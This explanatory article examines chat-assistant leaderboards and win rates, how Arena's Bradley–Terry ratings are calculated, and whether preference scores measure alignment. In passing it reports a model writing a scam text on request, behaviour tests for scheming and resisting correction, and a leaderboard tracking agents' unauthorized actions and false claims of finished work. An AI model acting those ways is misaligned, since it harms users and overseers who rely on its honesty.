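# Chat leaderboards and win rates as measures of AI alignment

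## What a preference score is and how it is computed

A preference score is a number computed from many comparisons between answers. In each comparison, two chat assistants (programs such as ChatGPT that answer people in conversation) get the same prompt, and a judge picks the better answer. The judge may be a person or another language model, the same kind of program that writes the answers. Since 2023, many academic papers on training assistants have reported these scores as evidence of how "aligned" a model is. In AI safety research, "aligned" usually means that a system is trying to do what people want. Researchers disagree about how much preference scores can show about that, and some of the disagreement is about how the scores are computed.

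*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) prints one such comparison in full. The user asks a multiple-choice question about what happens if the US Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market, and requests only the answer. One model, LLaMA-13B, replies with a sentence saying that the Fed does this to increase the money supply, while the other, Vicuna-13B, gives option A, that the money supply will increase. The user then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B lists three items that all repeat the phrase about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B writes three short paragraphs, on interest rates, inflation and employment. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, chooses Vicuna-13B and describes its answer as relevant and accurate and LLaMA-13B's as repetitive.

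Most people would probably choose Vicuna-13B's answer, as GPT-4 did, and it is the better of the two. But its first example wrongly says that the Fed's purchases push up interest rates on mortgages and car loans. Buying bonds raises their price and so normally pushes interest rates down. GPT-4's verdict does not mention the mistake.

LLaMA-13B is a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Vicuna-13B is LLaMA-13B after further training on conversations. Zheng and colleagues note that base models of this family do respectably on conventional tests such as the multiple-choice MMLU, but that people often dislike their answers to open questions. They wanted a measure that would reflect the difference.

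Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers, divides it into two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In the tutorial's example, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The better answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, while the worse one advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Developers can use thousands of such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would choose, and then adjust the assistant until the reward model scores its answers highly. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant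 on the pairs without a reward model.

Zeng and colleagues add that developers can evaluate the finished model by its win rate, according to human raters or a model judge. The test then has the same form as the training data, with one of two answers marked as better.

### Four measures

Most of the argument about preference scores concerns three benchmarks with model judges and one public voting site.

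AlpacaEval is the simplest of these leaderboards. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) describes a fixed set of 805 single prompts, chosen to resemble what visitors typed into the public demonstration of Alpaca, an early assistant from Stanford. The model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each prompt, and the baseline's answers stay the same for every model tested. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, receives both answers in random order and outputs a probability, such as 0.9, that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of the 805 probabilities, written as a percentage. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by construction. When the paper was written, Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, had a win rate of 29.0%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had 15.8%.

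A win rate depends on the baseline, so win rates against a weak model and against GPT-4 Turbo are not comparable. It also doesn't show the margin on individual prompts. A model that the judge favours slightly on every prompt, at 0.55 each time, gets the same 55% as a model that wins outright on 55% of the prompts and loses outright on the others. Papers often report the raw win rate alongside a length-controlled one, which estimates the result if both models' answers had been equally long.

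Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with ten in each of eight categories, such as roleplay and coding. Every question has a second turn that builds on the first. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10 without comparing them to a baseline model's, and a model's score is its average grade. For maths problems, Zheng and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 a reference solution, because they had found that a wrong answer could mislead it even on a problem it solved correctly when asked separately.

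Grading answers one at a time takes far fewer runs than comparing every pair of models. For forty models, grading takes 40 runs, while a full set of pairwise comparisons takes 780. But Zheng and colleagues warn that the grades may fail to separate two answers of nearly equal quality. They also warn that grades may shift when someone replaces the judge model with a newer one, so grades from different judges may not be comparable.

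Arena-Hard, released in 2024 by the team behind the public arena, consists of 500 hard prompts that visitors submitted to the arena. A language model screened visitors' prompts for qualities such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge. In the original version, GPT-4 Turbo is the judge and an early release of GPT-4 is the baseline model. The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, since a model judge may favour whichever answer comes first. The result is a win rate, as in AlpacaEval, but the baseline is different and far more of the prompts involve technical work.

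These benchmarks stand in for human votes, which are too slow and expensive to collect every time a developer changes a model. Dubois and colleagues call the arena a "silver standard" and judge AlpacaEval by how closely its ranking matches the arena's.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, working in a group called LMSYS, opened the arena in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. The site later became a company, LMArena, and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, and the site sends it to two models without showing their names. The visitor reads the answers side by side, continues the conversation if still undecided, and then votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for a choice between two answers because nobody could hold so many different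 users to one marking scheme. They also filter out conversations that mention a model's or company's name.

By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November 2026 is based on 9,241,799 votes and covers 427 models. LLaMA-13B, which lost on the bond question, ranks 426th, and Vicuna-13B ranks 393rd.

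Some of the newer votes come from people who had not set out to compare models. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly drawn models since March 2026, and has counted those votes towards the ratings since 12 May. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage when its developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. It now corrects for both effects.

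Developers can also enter unreleased models under codenames. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, such a model stays in the pool until its rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws it. The developer gets the result privately. A developer may test several variants this way before releasing any of them.

### From votes to ratings

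Raw win rates cannot rank 427 models fairly. There are 90,951 possible pairs, most of which meet rarely or never, and a model that mostly drew weak opponents would look better than an equal that drew strong ones. The arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives every model a single number, its rating R, and assumes that the gap between two ratings fixes the chance that one beats the other:

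P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the chance of winning is one half. A 200-point lead gives a chance of about 76%, according to University at Buffalo course notes on chess ratings, which use the same formula. A 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%.

A computer searches for the ratings that make the votes people cast most probable. With only two models, the gap can be calculated directly. If A beat B in 556 votes out of 1,000, the gap is 400 × log10(556/444), or about 39 points. With many models, the computer fits the ratings to all the votes together, so they can be used to predict results for pairs that never met. Suppose A beats B 64% of the time, a 100-point gap, and B beats C 64% of the time. The formula then puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A would win 76% of their contests. This prediction assumes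 that quality can be measured on a single scale. If C had a style that beat A in particular, a single rating per model could not show it.

The 10 and the 400 are conventions borrowed from chess. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that the arena's team multiplies the fitted numbers by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they look like chess ratings, a step they call "purely cosmetic". Adding 100 points to every model's rating would change none of the predictions, so a rating has no meaning on its own and does not measure how good the answers are in absolute terms. Ties do not record absolute quality either. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post on the rating system, states that a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. A vote of "both are bad" also counted as a tie, so two useless answers could affect the ratings in exactly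 the same way as two excellent ones.

People still call these numbers "Elo ratings", after the chess system that the arena used at first. Elo updates ratings after each game, so recent games count more than old ones. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but not language models with fixed weights. In December 2023, LMSYS switched to a method that fits all the votes at once, regardless of their order. Because this method assumes that a competitor stays the same, LMSYS also stopped pooling different versions of commercial models. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 then scored 49 points higher than the June version. LMSYS could not tell whether users really preferred the older version or whether the mix of users and opponents had changed in between.

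IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly digest of the arena's leaderboards, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 for 16 to 22 November 2026, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 22nd with 1488. Arena's own page also shows 1527 at the top. The gap is 39 points. Dividing −39 by 400 gives −0.0975, 10 to that power is about 0.799, and adding 1 and taking the reciprocal gives 0.556, so the model in first place should beat the model in 22nd place about 55.6% of the time.

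Even that figure counts half of the ties as wins. If one vote in five between these two were a tie, Gemini 4 Carbon would win about 46% of the votes outright and lose about 34%. A single user may therefore not notice the difference between the two models, even though they are 21 places apart on the leaderboard.

The ratings also have a margin of error, which shrinks as votes come in. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 1527 was based on 4,262 votes and had a margin of 10 points either way, while Kimi K3's 1488 was based on 44,364 votes and had a margin of 4. Within those margins, Gemini 4 Carbon's expected win rate against Kimi K3 could be anywhere from 53.6% to 57.6%. Arena therefore prints a "rank spread" next to each rank, showing the range of places a model could hold given everyone's margins, and treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. Among the ten leading models in the November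 table, two others, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Neon, have margins that reach above the bottom of Gemini 4 Carbon's, so the leader could be third.

Arena can extend the same calculation with terms for the length and formatting of answers, an adjustment that LMSYS (2024) introduced as style control.

The Bradley–Terry formula is also used in training. Zeng and colleagues show that developers who train a reward model on pairs of answers usually fit it with this formula, which here scores answers instead of models. Both uses reduce many people's choices to a single scale of better and worse.

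### What "aligned" can mean

People sometimes call an assistant aligned to mean that it is trying to do what its user or operator wants. Safety researchers call this intent alignment. It depends on the system's aims, so a weak model that tries to do the task and fails can still be aligned in this sense. A model that has other aims is not, however capable it is.

Alignment can also mean that the assistant is helpful, honest and harmless, a standard that researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2021 and many later papers adopted. This standard concerns the assistant's conduct, and it can require disappointing the user by declining a dangerous request or pointing out that a business plan will not work.

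Preference scores are closest to the sense of "alignment" in which an assistant is aligned if it produces answers people prefer. Chiang and colleagues open their paper on Chatbot Arena by saying that "alignment with human preferences" is difficult to evaluate, and Zheng and colleagues use nearly the same words for what MT-Bench measures.

Preference and alignment often go together, since people vote against an unhelpful assistant that ignores their question. But the two can easily differ. A visitor who asks for help with something harmful may well vote for the model that complies over the one that refuses, and a visitor who has written a bad poem may vote for the model that admires it. Vicuna-13B's paragraph on interest rates won its comparison and misinformed the user, though nothing suggests that the model was trying to do anything other than answer. A model could also write excellent chat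 replies while behaving badly in settings that voters never see, such as when it has access to someone's files.

A definition of alignment can easily mix intention, preference and honesty. Zeng and colleagues' tutorial, for example, loosely defines alignment as a guarantee that a system will produce outcomes "intended or preferred by the human user", without side effects such as deception or manipulation. The tutorial then names the win rate as the evaluation for models trained on preferences, but the win rate directly measures only the preference part of that definition.

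Other researchers test how models behave. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) divides alignment into 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction from the people in charge) and scheming (pursuing hidden aims while seeming to cooperate). It tests 24 models on 904 scenarios written to bring out those behaviours. As in AlpacaEval, a model judge does the scoring, but it judges whether the tested model behaved in a particular way instead of which of two answers is better.

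The company that runs the arena has used the word "alignment" in both ways. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of its public ranking software, refers to AI's "alignment with the needs and preferences of all users". In October 2026 Arena launched a separate leaderboard called the Alignment Index. It uses data from sessions in which models carry out tasks with tools, and it tracks failures such as unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have completed the work. A high rank on the text leaderboard is not part of that description.

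A test has construct validity, a term from psychology, if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. The written theory test for a driving licence measures knowledge of road signs and rules of priority, and two examiners who mark the same paper will reach the same total. If the licensing office started to publish the results as "safe driving scores", the marking would be just as consistent, but that would not show that the scores measure safe driving. Someone would have to find out whether people with high marks have fewer accidents, and whether the marks depend on reading speed or mostly reflect years of schooling. If driving schools began to drill their pupils on the question bank, any earlier link between marks and safety might also disappear.

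There is little doubt that a preference score measures what its judges prefer. How much more evidence it needs as a measure of alignment depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that people prefer the model's answers, it is nearly enough to show that the judges choose as people in general would. If it means that the model is honest, somebody has to check whether the winning answers are true, and the bond question is a small piece of evidence against the score. If it means that the model is trying to do what the user wants, votes on chat answers may not be able to show this, because a model with quite different aims could write the same answers.

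## How post-training papers came to report preference scores as alignment

Researchers first used preference scores to measure how well a model follows instructions. In 2023 some began to present the same scores as a measure of alignment, and by October one influential paper treated them as tests of "intent alignment".

The method of training assistants on preferences goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in the 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. To make the model follow instructions, OpenAI had people compare its answers and trained it to produce more of the kind they chose. People's choices were also the main test of the result.

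### From instruction-following to "human alignment"

In *AlpacaFarm* (May 2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues replaced human judges with prompted language models. They built 13 simulated judges by varying the model and the prompt. Judging 1,000 outputs this way cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human judges. They scored each model by its win rate against Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time, and presented this win rate as a measure of the "quality" of its answers to instructions.

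They also assembled AlpacaEval's 805 prompts from five existing test sets. One prompt asks for the causes of the Great Depression, another for toys that encourage imaginative play, and a third for a rap version of a Martin Luther King speech. Anthropic had collected data on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the 129 prompts taken from Anthropic are from its helpfulness test set. The 805 prompts probably include few requests that a model ought to refuse. AlpacaEval's creators subtitled it "An automatic evaluator of instruction-following models".

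In *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*, published the same month, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it only "the style or format for interacting with users". If so, a few good examples should be enough to align it. They fine-tuned the largest LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, most of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow.

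Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on 300 prompts, 230 of which they wrote themselves and 70 of which came from Reddit. For each prompt, crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with another model's and marked one as better or neither as significantly better. They rated LIMA's answer as better than GPT-4's or level with it in 43% of cases. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against Davinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Zhou and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the same instructions as the crowd workers and found largely the same pattern. GPT-4 rated LIMA's answer as better than its own 19% of the time.

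Zhou and colleagues took these results as strong support for their hypothesis. That is reasonable on their definition, since a preference test is a natural way to find out whether a model has learned a style that suits users. They checked safety separately from the preference votes, using the 30 test prompts that were potentially sensitive. LIMA responded safely to 24 of them, including six of the ten with a malicious purpose.

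In a smaller experiment, they trained several smaller models on different data and used ChatGPT as the only judge, asking it to grade the helpfulness of the answers from 1 to 6. Training on answers filtered for quality raised the average grade by half a point. From results like this, they concluded that better answers and more varied prompts help "for the purpose of alignment", although ChatGPT had graded only helpfulness.

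A month later Zheng and colleagues turned this into a general argument about evaluation. They complained that exams such as MMLU "cannot effectively tell the difference" between "aligned models" and base models. In their view, the exams test core capability but miss "alignment with human preference", such as the ability to follow instructions accurately over several turns of a conversation. They called for an automated way to evaluate "LLM alignment with human preferences" and recommended that developers use both kinds of benchmark to check a model's "core capabilities and human alignment".

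The longer phrase specifies that the model is aligned with people's preferences. "Human alignment" leaves out the preferences, and a safety researcher could easily take it to mean much more. The pairing also suggests that whatever exams miss is alignment, but following instructions over several turns is itself a capability. MT-Bench isn't purely a test of alignment either, since Zheng and colleagues designed it partly to distinguish models by core capabilities such as reasoning and maths.

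"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" justified using models like GPT-4 as judges on the grounds that they are often trained with human feedback and so "already exhibit strong human alignment". The paper also tested this assumption and found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

They are more cautious in their discussion section, where they write that the paper emphasises helpfulness but "largely neglects safety", and that honesty and harmlessness are also "crucial" for an assistant. Even within helpfulness, a single score combines accuracy, relevance and creativity. They expected that researchers could use similar methods to evaluate honesty and harmlessness by changing the judge's prompt. This may be hard for honesty, because a new prompt helps only if the judge can spot errors such as the one GPT-4 missed in the bond question.

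### Zephyr

Zheng and colleagues had written about alignment with preferences. In *ZEPHYR*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) instead aimed to produce a small model "aligned to user intent". They belonged to a team that called itself "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

"Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment" says that small models trained to imitate larger ones are not "intent aligned", meaning that they do not behave "in a manner that aligns with human users' preferences". It adds that "intention alignment has been difficult to quantify", but that MT-Bench and AlpacaEval "specifically target this behavior". Because the paper defines intent alignment by what users prefer, a preference benchmark measures it almost by definition. The abstract defines "unaligned" differently, as not responding well to natural prompts.

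For safety researchers, intent alignment depends on a system's aims, not on whether users like its answers. AlpacaEval was introduced as a test of instruction-following, and it was Tunstall and colleagues who treated it as a measure of intent alignment.

They started from Mistral 7B, an open base model, and trained it in three steps without any new human judgments:

1. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They had begun with 1.47 million, but the resulting model made capitalisation errors and prefaced answers with remarks such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. So they corrected the capitalisation and filtered the data.
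2. They took a public dataset, UltraFeedback, in which four models answer each of 64,000 prompts and GPT-4 scores the answers on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. The answer with the highest average became the better one of a pair, and a random choice from the other three became the worse one.
3. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation.

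In place of a reward model, the third step uses the assistant's own probabilities. For each answer, a program compares the probability that the model now gives to that text with the probability it gave before this step. The natural logarithm of the ratio is the answer's gain, g. The method then treats the gains like ratings in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(better answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(g_better − g_worse)))

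Tunstall and colleagues set β to 0.1. Before training, both gains are zero and the formula gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the gains are 0.69 and −0.69. Multiplying their difference, 1.39, by β gives 0.139, and the formula then gives 0.535. Training adjusts the model to raise this figure towards 1 across all the pairs, which makes the answers that GPT-4 scored highly more probable. Honesty affects the training only as one of the criteria averaged in GPT-4's scores.

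The training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. The finished model, Zephyr-7B, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.60% on AlpacaEval. These are some of the rows from the results table:

| Model | Size | "Align" | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-Chat | 7B | dSFT | 5.42 | not listed |
| Zephyr | 7B | dDPO | 7.34 | 90.60% |
| Vicuna v1.3 | 33B | dSFT | 7.12 | 88.99% |
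| Llama 2 Chat | 70B | RLHF | 6.86 | 92.66% |
| GPT-4 | not public | RLHF | 8.99 | 95.28% |

The column headed "Align" lists training methods. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, DPO is direct preference optimisation, and the "d" stands for "distilled", meaning the training data came from other models. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the older method, which uses a reward model. In this table, alignment is something developers do to a model, and the two scores measure how well it worked.

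Zephyr beat Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size, on MT-Bench and scored within the margin of error of it on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval then compared models against Davinci003, which is much weaker than the later baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, so win rates from that period are far higher than later ones.

Another table compares "different alignment methods". A version that skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to preference optimisation scored only 4.76 on MT-Bench and 30.76% on AlpacaEval. Tunstall and colleagues found from its answers that it had trouble with the format of a chat. When asked what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second, it correctly answers second, but then keeps printing the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. The low score is fair because users would dislike this, but the fault has little to do with the model's goals.

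Tunstall and colleagues write that they are mainly concerned with intent alignment "for helpfulness", and that the work does not consider safety, such as whether the models produce harmful output or give illegal advice. In an appendix, they show both the fine-tuned model and the final Zephyr writing a scam text message on request, with Zephyr adding a disclaimer that the message is for educational purposes. This may even count as aligned on the paper's own definition, since the user gets what they intended, but it fails the standard of helpful, honest and harmless.

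The Zephyr paper also reports that the model scored 57.44 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. This is the closest the paper comes to testing honesty, and the score is listed with the exam results in a table of "academic benchmark results".

The Zephyr paper names its use of GPT-4 as a judge as its main limitation, because GPT-4 is known to favour models trained on its own output and "verbose, but potentially incorrect responses". GPT-4 had also scored the answers used to train Zephyr, so the same model judged both the training data and the test results.

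### The wording from 2024 to 2026

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, reused Zephyr's training pipeline for half of their set-ups. SimPO is a variant of direct preference optimisation that drops the comparison with the model's earlier probabilities and scores an answer by its average log-probability per word or piece of a word. The paper begins with the aim of aligning models with "human values and intentions" so that they are "helpful, honest, and harmless". The main evaluation uses AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Meng and colleagues raised the length-controlled win rate of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, from 51.1% to 72.4%, and its place in the arena from 36th to 25th.

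Meng and colleagues accurately call the three tests "instruction-following benchmarks", but a reader who sees the 72.4% after the opening sentence could easily take it as a measure of all three qualities. The team also encouraged other researchers to adopt their set-ups "for better and fairer comparisons", and some did.

By late 2025, researchers had defined this usage explicitly. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) begin the abstract of *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* by saying that alignment with human preferences requires models to be "helpful, honest, safe" and to follow instructions precisely. In a footnote, they define "LLM alignment" more narrowly as "general capabilities in following human instructions and providing helpful, high-quality responses", which they say goes beyond safety or harmlessness. This definition makes alignment a set of capabilities, whereas Zheng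 and colleagues had treated core capabilities and human alignment as two things to measure.

Liu and colleagues call tests with model judges, such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, "automatic alignment benchmarks", and they propose a new one, AlignEval. It tests whether a model can pick which of two answers a trusted judge preferred. Other models wrote the answers, and the tested model's own answers are not examined. Liu and colleagues had found that models which do this well also tend to write answers that the judge prefers. When they check AlignEval against the arena, whose ranking it matches closely, they treat that ranking as the one a test of alignment should reproduce. A footnote explains what they mean by alignment, but someone who sees only the title may expect a test that includes honesty and safety.

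In the abstract of *InSPO*, Li, Lan and Qi (2025) take their training method's improvements in win rates and length-controlled scores as validation that it leads to "more robust and human-aligned LLMs". They also write that an aligned model's behaviour should reflect the true distribution of human preferences, a definition that makes win rates relevant evidence of alignment.

Other researchers describe the scores as measuring both instruction following and alignment, or avoid the word "alignment" for them. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) describes a way to train a larger assistant on the outputs of a smaller one. Its methods section introduces AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard as "instruction-following benchmarks", but their results appear under the heading "Weak-to-Strong Alignment Results".

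Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, followed Meng and colleagues' set-up and reported the same three benchmarks under "Conversation Tasks". Their main experiments are on maths problems. They too speak in general terms of aligning models with human preferences, but from the chat scores they conclude only that their method makes a model better at "generating more preferred responses", which accurately describes what the benchmarks measure.

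Oi and colleagues' results also show that using the single label "alignment" for different scores can hide large differences between them. Their method raised the length-controlled win rate of an 8B Llama 3 model from 26.0% to 45.8%, but raised its MT-Bench grade only from 6.9 to 7.1 out of ten. These results are easy to reconcile because the two conversation tests use different scales and prompts, but if both scores measured alignment, it would be hard to say whether alignment had improved a lot or hardly at all.

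The usage was still current in August 2026. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) looked for unclear prompts in preference data, had GPT-4o rewrite them, and trained models on the new answers. In an appendix, they introduce their tests with the words "LLM alignment is evaluated using three benchmarks". These are MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Evol-Instruct (a set of prompts of varying difficulty), all scored by model judges. A few lines later, they call two of the three "alignment benchmarks designed to evaluate instruction-following capabilities".

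In the main text, Lee and colleagues report "alignment gains" of up to 8 percentage points. For example, an 8B Llama 3 model's win rate on MT-Bench against GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 39.7% to 47.8%. Safety is one of the seven criteria for rewriting prompts, but these results include no separate safety score for the trained models. Some scores also moved in opposite directions. In one comparison, the rewritten prompts raised a model's MT-Bench win rate from 51.9% to 54.4% but lowered its average MT-Bench grade from 5.68 to 5.49, so whether the model became more aligned depends on which measure is used. Lee and colleagues suggest that such drops often come from tasks that demand a strict output format.

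A handful of papers cannot show which label is more common. Finding out would require recording how each paper in a large sample labels these scores, with a separate category for papers that use both labels.

### Why the label stuck

Researchers rarely explain why they call preference scores "alignment", so the reasons are partly guesswork. One is probably that they already called the training stage "alignment", which made it natural to call any improvement in its results an improvement in alignment. Li and colleagues use "post-training alignment" for everything that happens to a model after it has learned to predict text, including supervised fine-tuning. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* uses "pre-alignment" and "post-alignment" for models before and after direct preference optimisation. Its "pre-alignment" models are Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, which their developers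 had already trained as assistants.

The scores were also cheap and quick to produce. A researcher could get a win rate in an afternoon. A paper on training methods needs many comparisons. Meng and colleagues compare ten versions of a model in each of four set-ups, which at 805 prompts per version requires 32,200 comparisons for AlpacaEval alone. At the 2023 prices in *AlpacaFarm*, these would cost about $190 with simulated judges and about $9,700 with human judges. Researchers who wanted to report something about alignment had no equally cheap and standard test of a model's goals or of how it behaves when unobserved.

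Finally, developers needed a name for the difference between a chat model and a base model, because older exams such as MMLU barely measured it. LLaMA-13B, a base model, scored 47.0 on MMLU and 2.61 on MT-Bench, while the chat model Vicuna-13B scored 52.1 and 6.39. The contrast is sharper for a 7B version of Vicuna that Zheng and colleagues trained on only 3,000 conversations. Its MMLU score rose from 35.2 to 37.3, while its MT-Bench score more than doubled, from 2.74 to 5.95. It was still well below LLaMA-13B on MMLU, but far above it on MT-Bench. "Alignment" was a convenient word for the difference, but Zheng and colleagues also describe it more modestly, writing that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model "a style preferred by GPT-4".

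## Three views of what a preference score measures

Researchers who compute preference scores the same way disagree about what the scores measure. Some define an aligned assistant as one whose answers people prefer, so for them a preference score measures alignment directly. Others think it measures helpfulness, which is only part of alignment, and want papers to label it as helpfulness. A third group thinks it doesn't measure alignment at all, either because alignment depends on what a system is trying to do or because preferences are the wrong standard for an assistant.

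### Alignment as being preferred

Suppose someone asks for a poem for their grandmother's eightieth birthday. The request has no single correct answer, but the person asking knows the grandmother and whether the family would rather laugh or cry. If they prefer one poem to another, it is hard to see who could overrule them.

Zheng and colleagues observe that most prompts in MT-Bench and the arena are open-ended. A simple program cannot grade the replies, and neither can older methods that measure how closely a text resembles a reference answer. They therefore describe human preferences as "a direct measure of a chatbot's utility" in open-ended conversation.

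Chiang and colleagues add that for many complex tasks a correct answer is hard to establish and sometimes doesn't exist. They sorted the arena's prompts into 600 topic clusters, which included poetry, travel itineraries and film recommendations. They also had graduate students recheck a sample of votes, looking up facts as they went. The students sometimes disagreed with each other, which Chiang and colleagues attribute mostly to prompts with no correct answer.

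Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" in their slides for a 2024 conference. An exam tests one component of an assistant, such as its knowledge of chemistry. On this view, the purpose of all the components is to satisfy the user.

The argument also has a democratic side. If researchers write a marking scheme, their taste replaces the users'. In an introduction to its site, LMArena says a model "just has to be better, in the eyes of the community". It stresses that visitors vote on their own prompts without pay, and that everyone should be able to contribute to AI progress.

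This argument supports the arena much better than it supports AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, because it rests on the authority of the person who made the request. In those two benchmarks, GPT-4 judges answers to requests it didn't make. Researchers wrote MT-Bench's request for a blog post about Hawaii, for example, and no user was waiting for the post. A model judge can at best predict what a user would have chosen, so its verdicts have authority only to the extent that the prediction is accurate.

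### The formal argument for win rates

*Preference learning made easy* (2025), subtitled "Everything should be understood through win rate", makes a mathematical case for the measure. It begins with the way preference data come about. Someone draws a prompt x and two answers to it, and a judge marks one of them as better. With enough of these judgments, a researcher can estimate P(y beats y₀ | x), the probability that the judge prefers answer y to answer y₀. Now suppose the researcher wants to evaluate a model and has nothing else to go on. The argument places two conditions on the evaluation:

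- *Preference-consistency.* The evaluation has to follow the judges' choices. A model shouldn't gain by swapping an answer for one that the judges like less.
- *Prevalence-consistency.* The evaluation has to weight answers by how often they occur. An answer that the model gives nine times in ten counts nine times as much as one that it gives once in ten.

The paper proves that every evaluation meeting both conditions has the same form, which it calls an h-win rate:

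W = average of h(P(y beats y₀ | x)) over prompts x, the model's answers y and the baseline's answers y₀

Here h is a function that increases with the probability. If h leaves the probability unchanged, W is the ordinary win rate. Suppose a model gives one answer to a prompt 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time. The judges prefer the common answer to the baseline's with probability 0.3 and the rare one with probability 0.8. The model's win rate on that prompt is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 35%.

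Other common measures violate one of the conditions. Ranking accuracy violates prevalence-consistency. It is the share of pairs of pre-written answers in which the model assigns a higher probability to the better answer. The model in the example could rank every pair correctly and still have a win rate of 35%, because it might never write either answer in those pairs itself.

Average reward, the average score that a reward model gives to the assistant's answers, is a closer alternative to win rate. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of winning, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference between the two answers' rewards. Taking the log-odds as h then gives the assistant's average reward minus the baseline's, so average reward is a form of win rate. Real preferences need not follow the formula, and when they don't, the equivalence fails.

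This is a good argument for preferring win rates to ranking accuracy, but the result can depend on the researcher's choice of h, baseline and prompts. Suppose the judges prefer model A's answer to the baseline's with probability 0.6 on every prompt, and model B's with probability 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.2 on the rest. A has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% to 59.5%. With log-odds as h, B is far ahead, with an average of 1.60 to A's 0.41. A model may also do well against a terse baseline and badly against a chatty one.

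The largest gap is that the theorem takes the judges' preferences as given. If a company instructed its judges to pick the ruder answer, both conditions would be just as reasonable, the proof would still hold, and the win rate would be the correct measure of rudeness. The paper's summary limits the result to evaluations grounded in preference data "alone". Someone who cares about honesty usually has other information, such as whether a statement is true, and the theorem is no reason to ignore it. The theorem shows how to evaluate a model by a given set of preferences, but it can't show that satisfying those preferences is alignment.

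### When the user is wrong

Users know what they want but may not be able to tell whether an answer provides it. Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in the matter, published an arena vote about cake pans. The winning answer treats a 9-inch round pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, while the losing answer correctly says that they differ. The round pan has a base of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one has 117, so a baker who trusted the winning answer could overfill the round pan. Surge AI thinks the wrong answer won because it looked more confident.

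The visitor presumably wanted a cake. If so, the vote went against the visitor's own wishes, and the argument for deferring to users becomes an argument against relying on the score.

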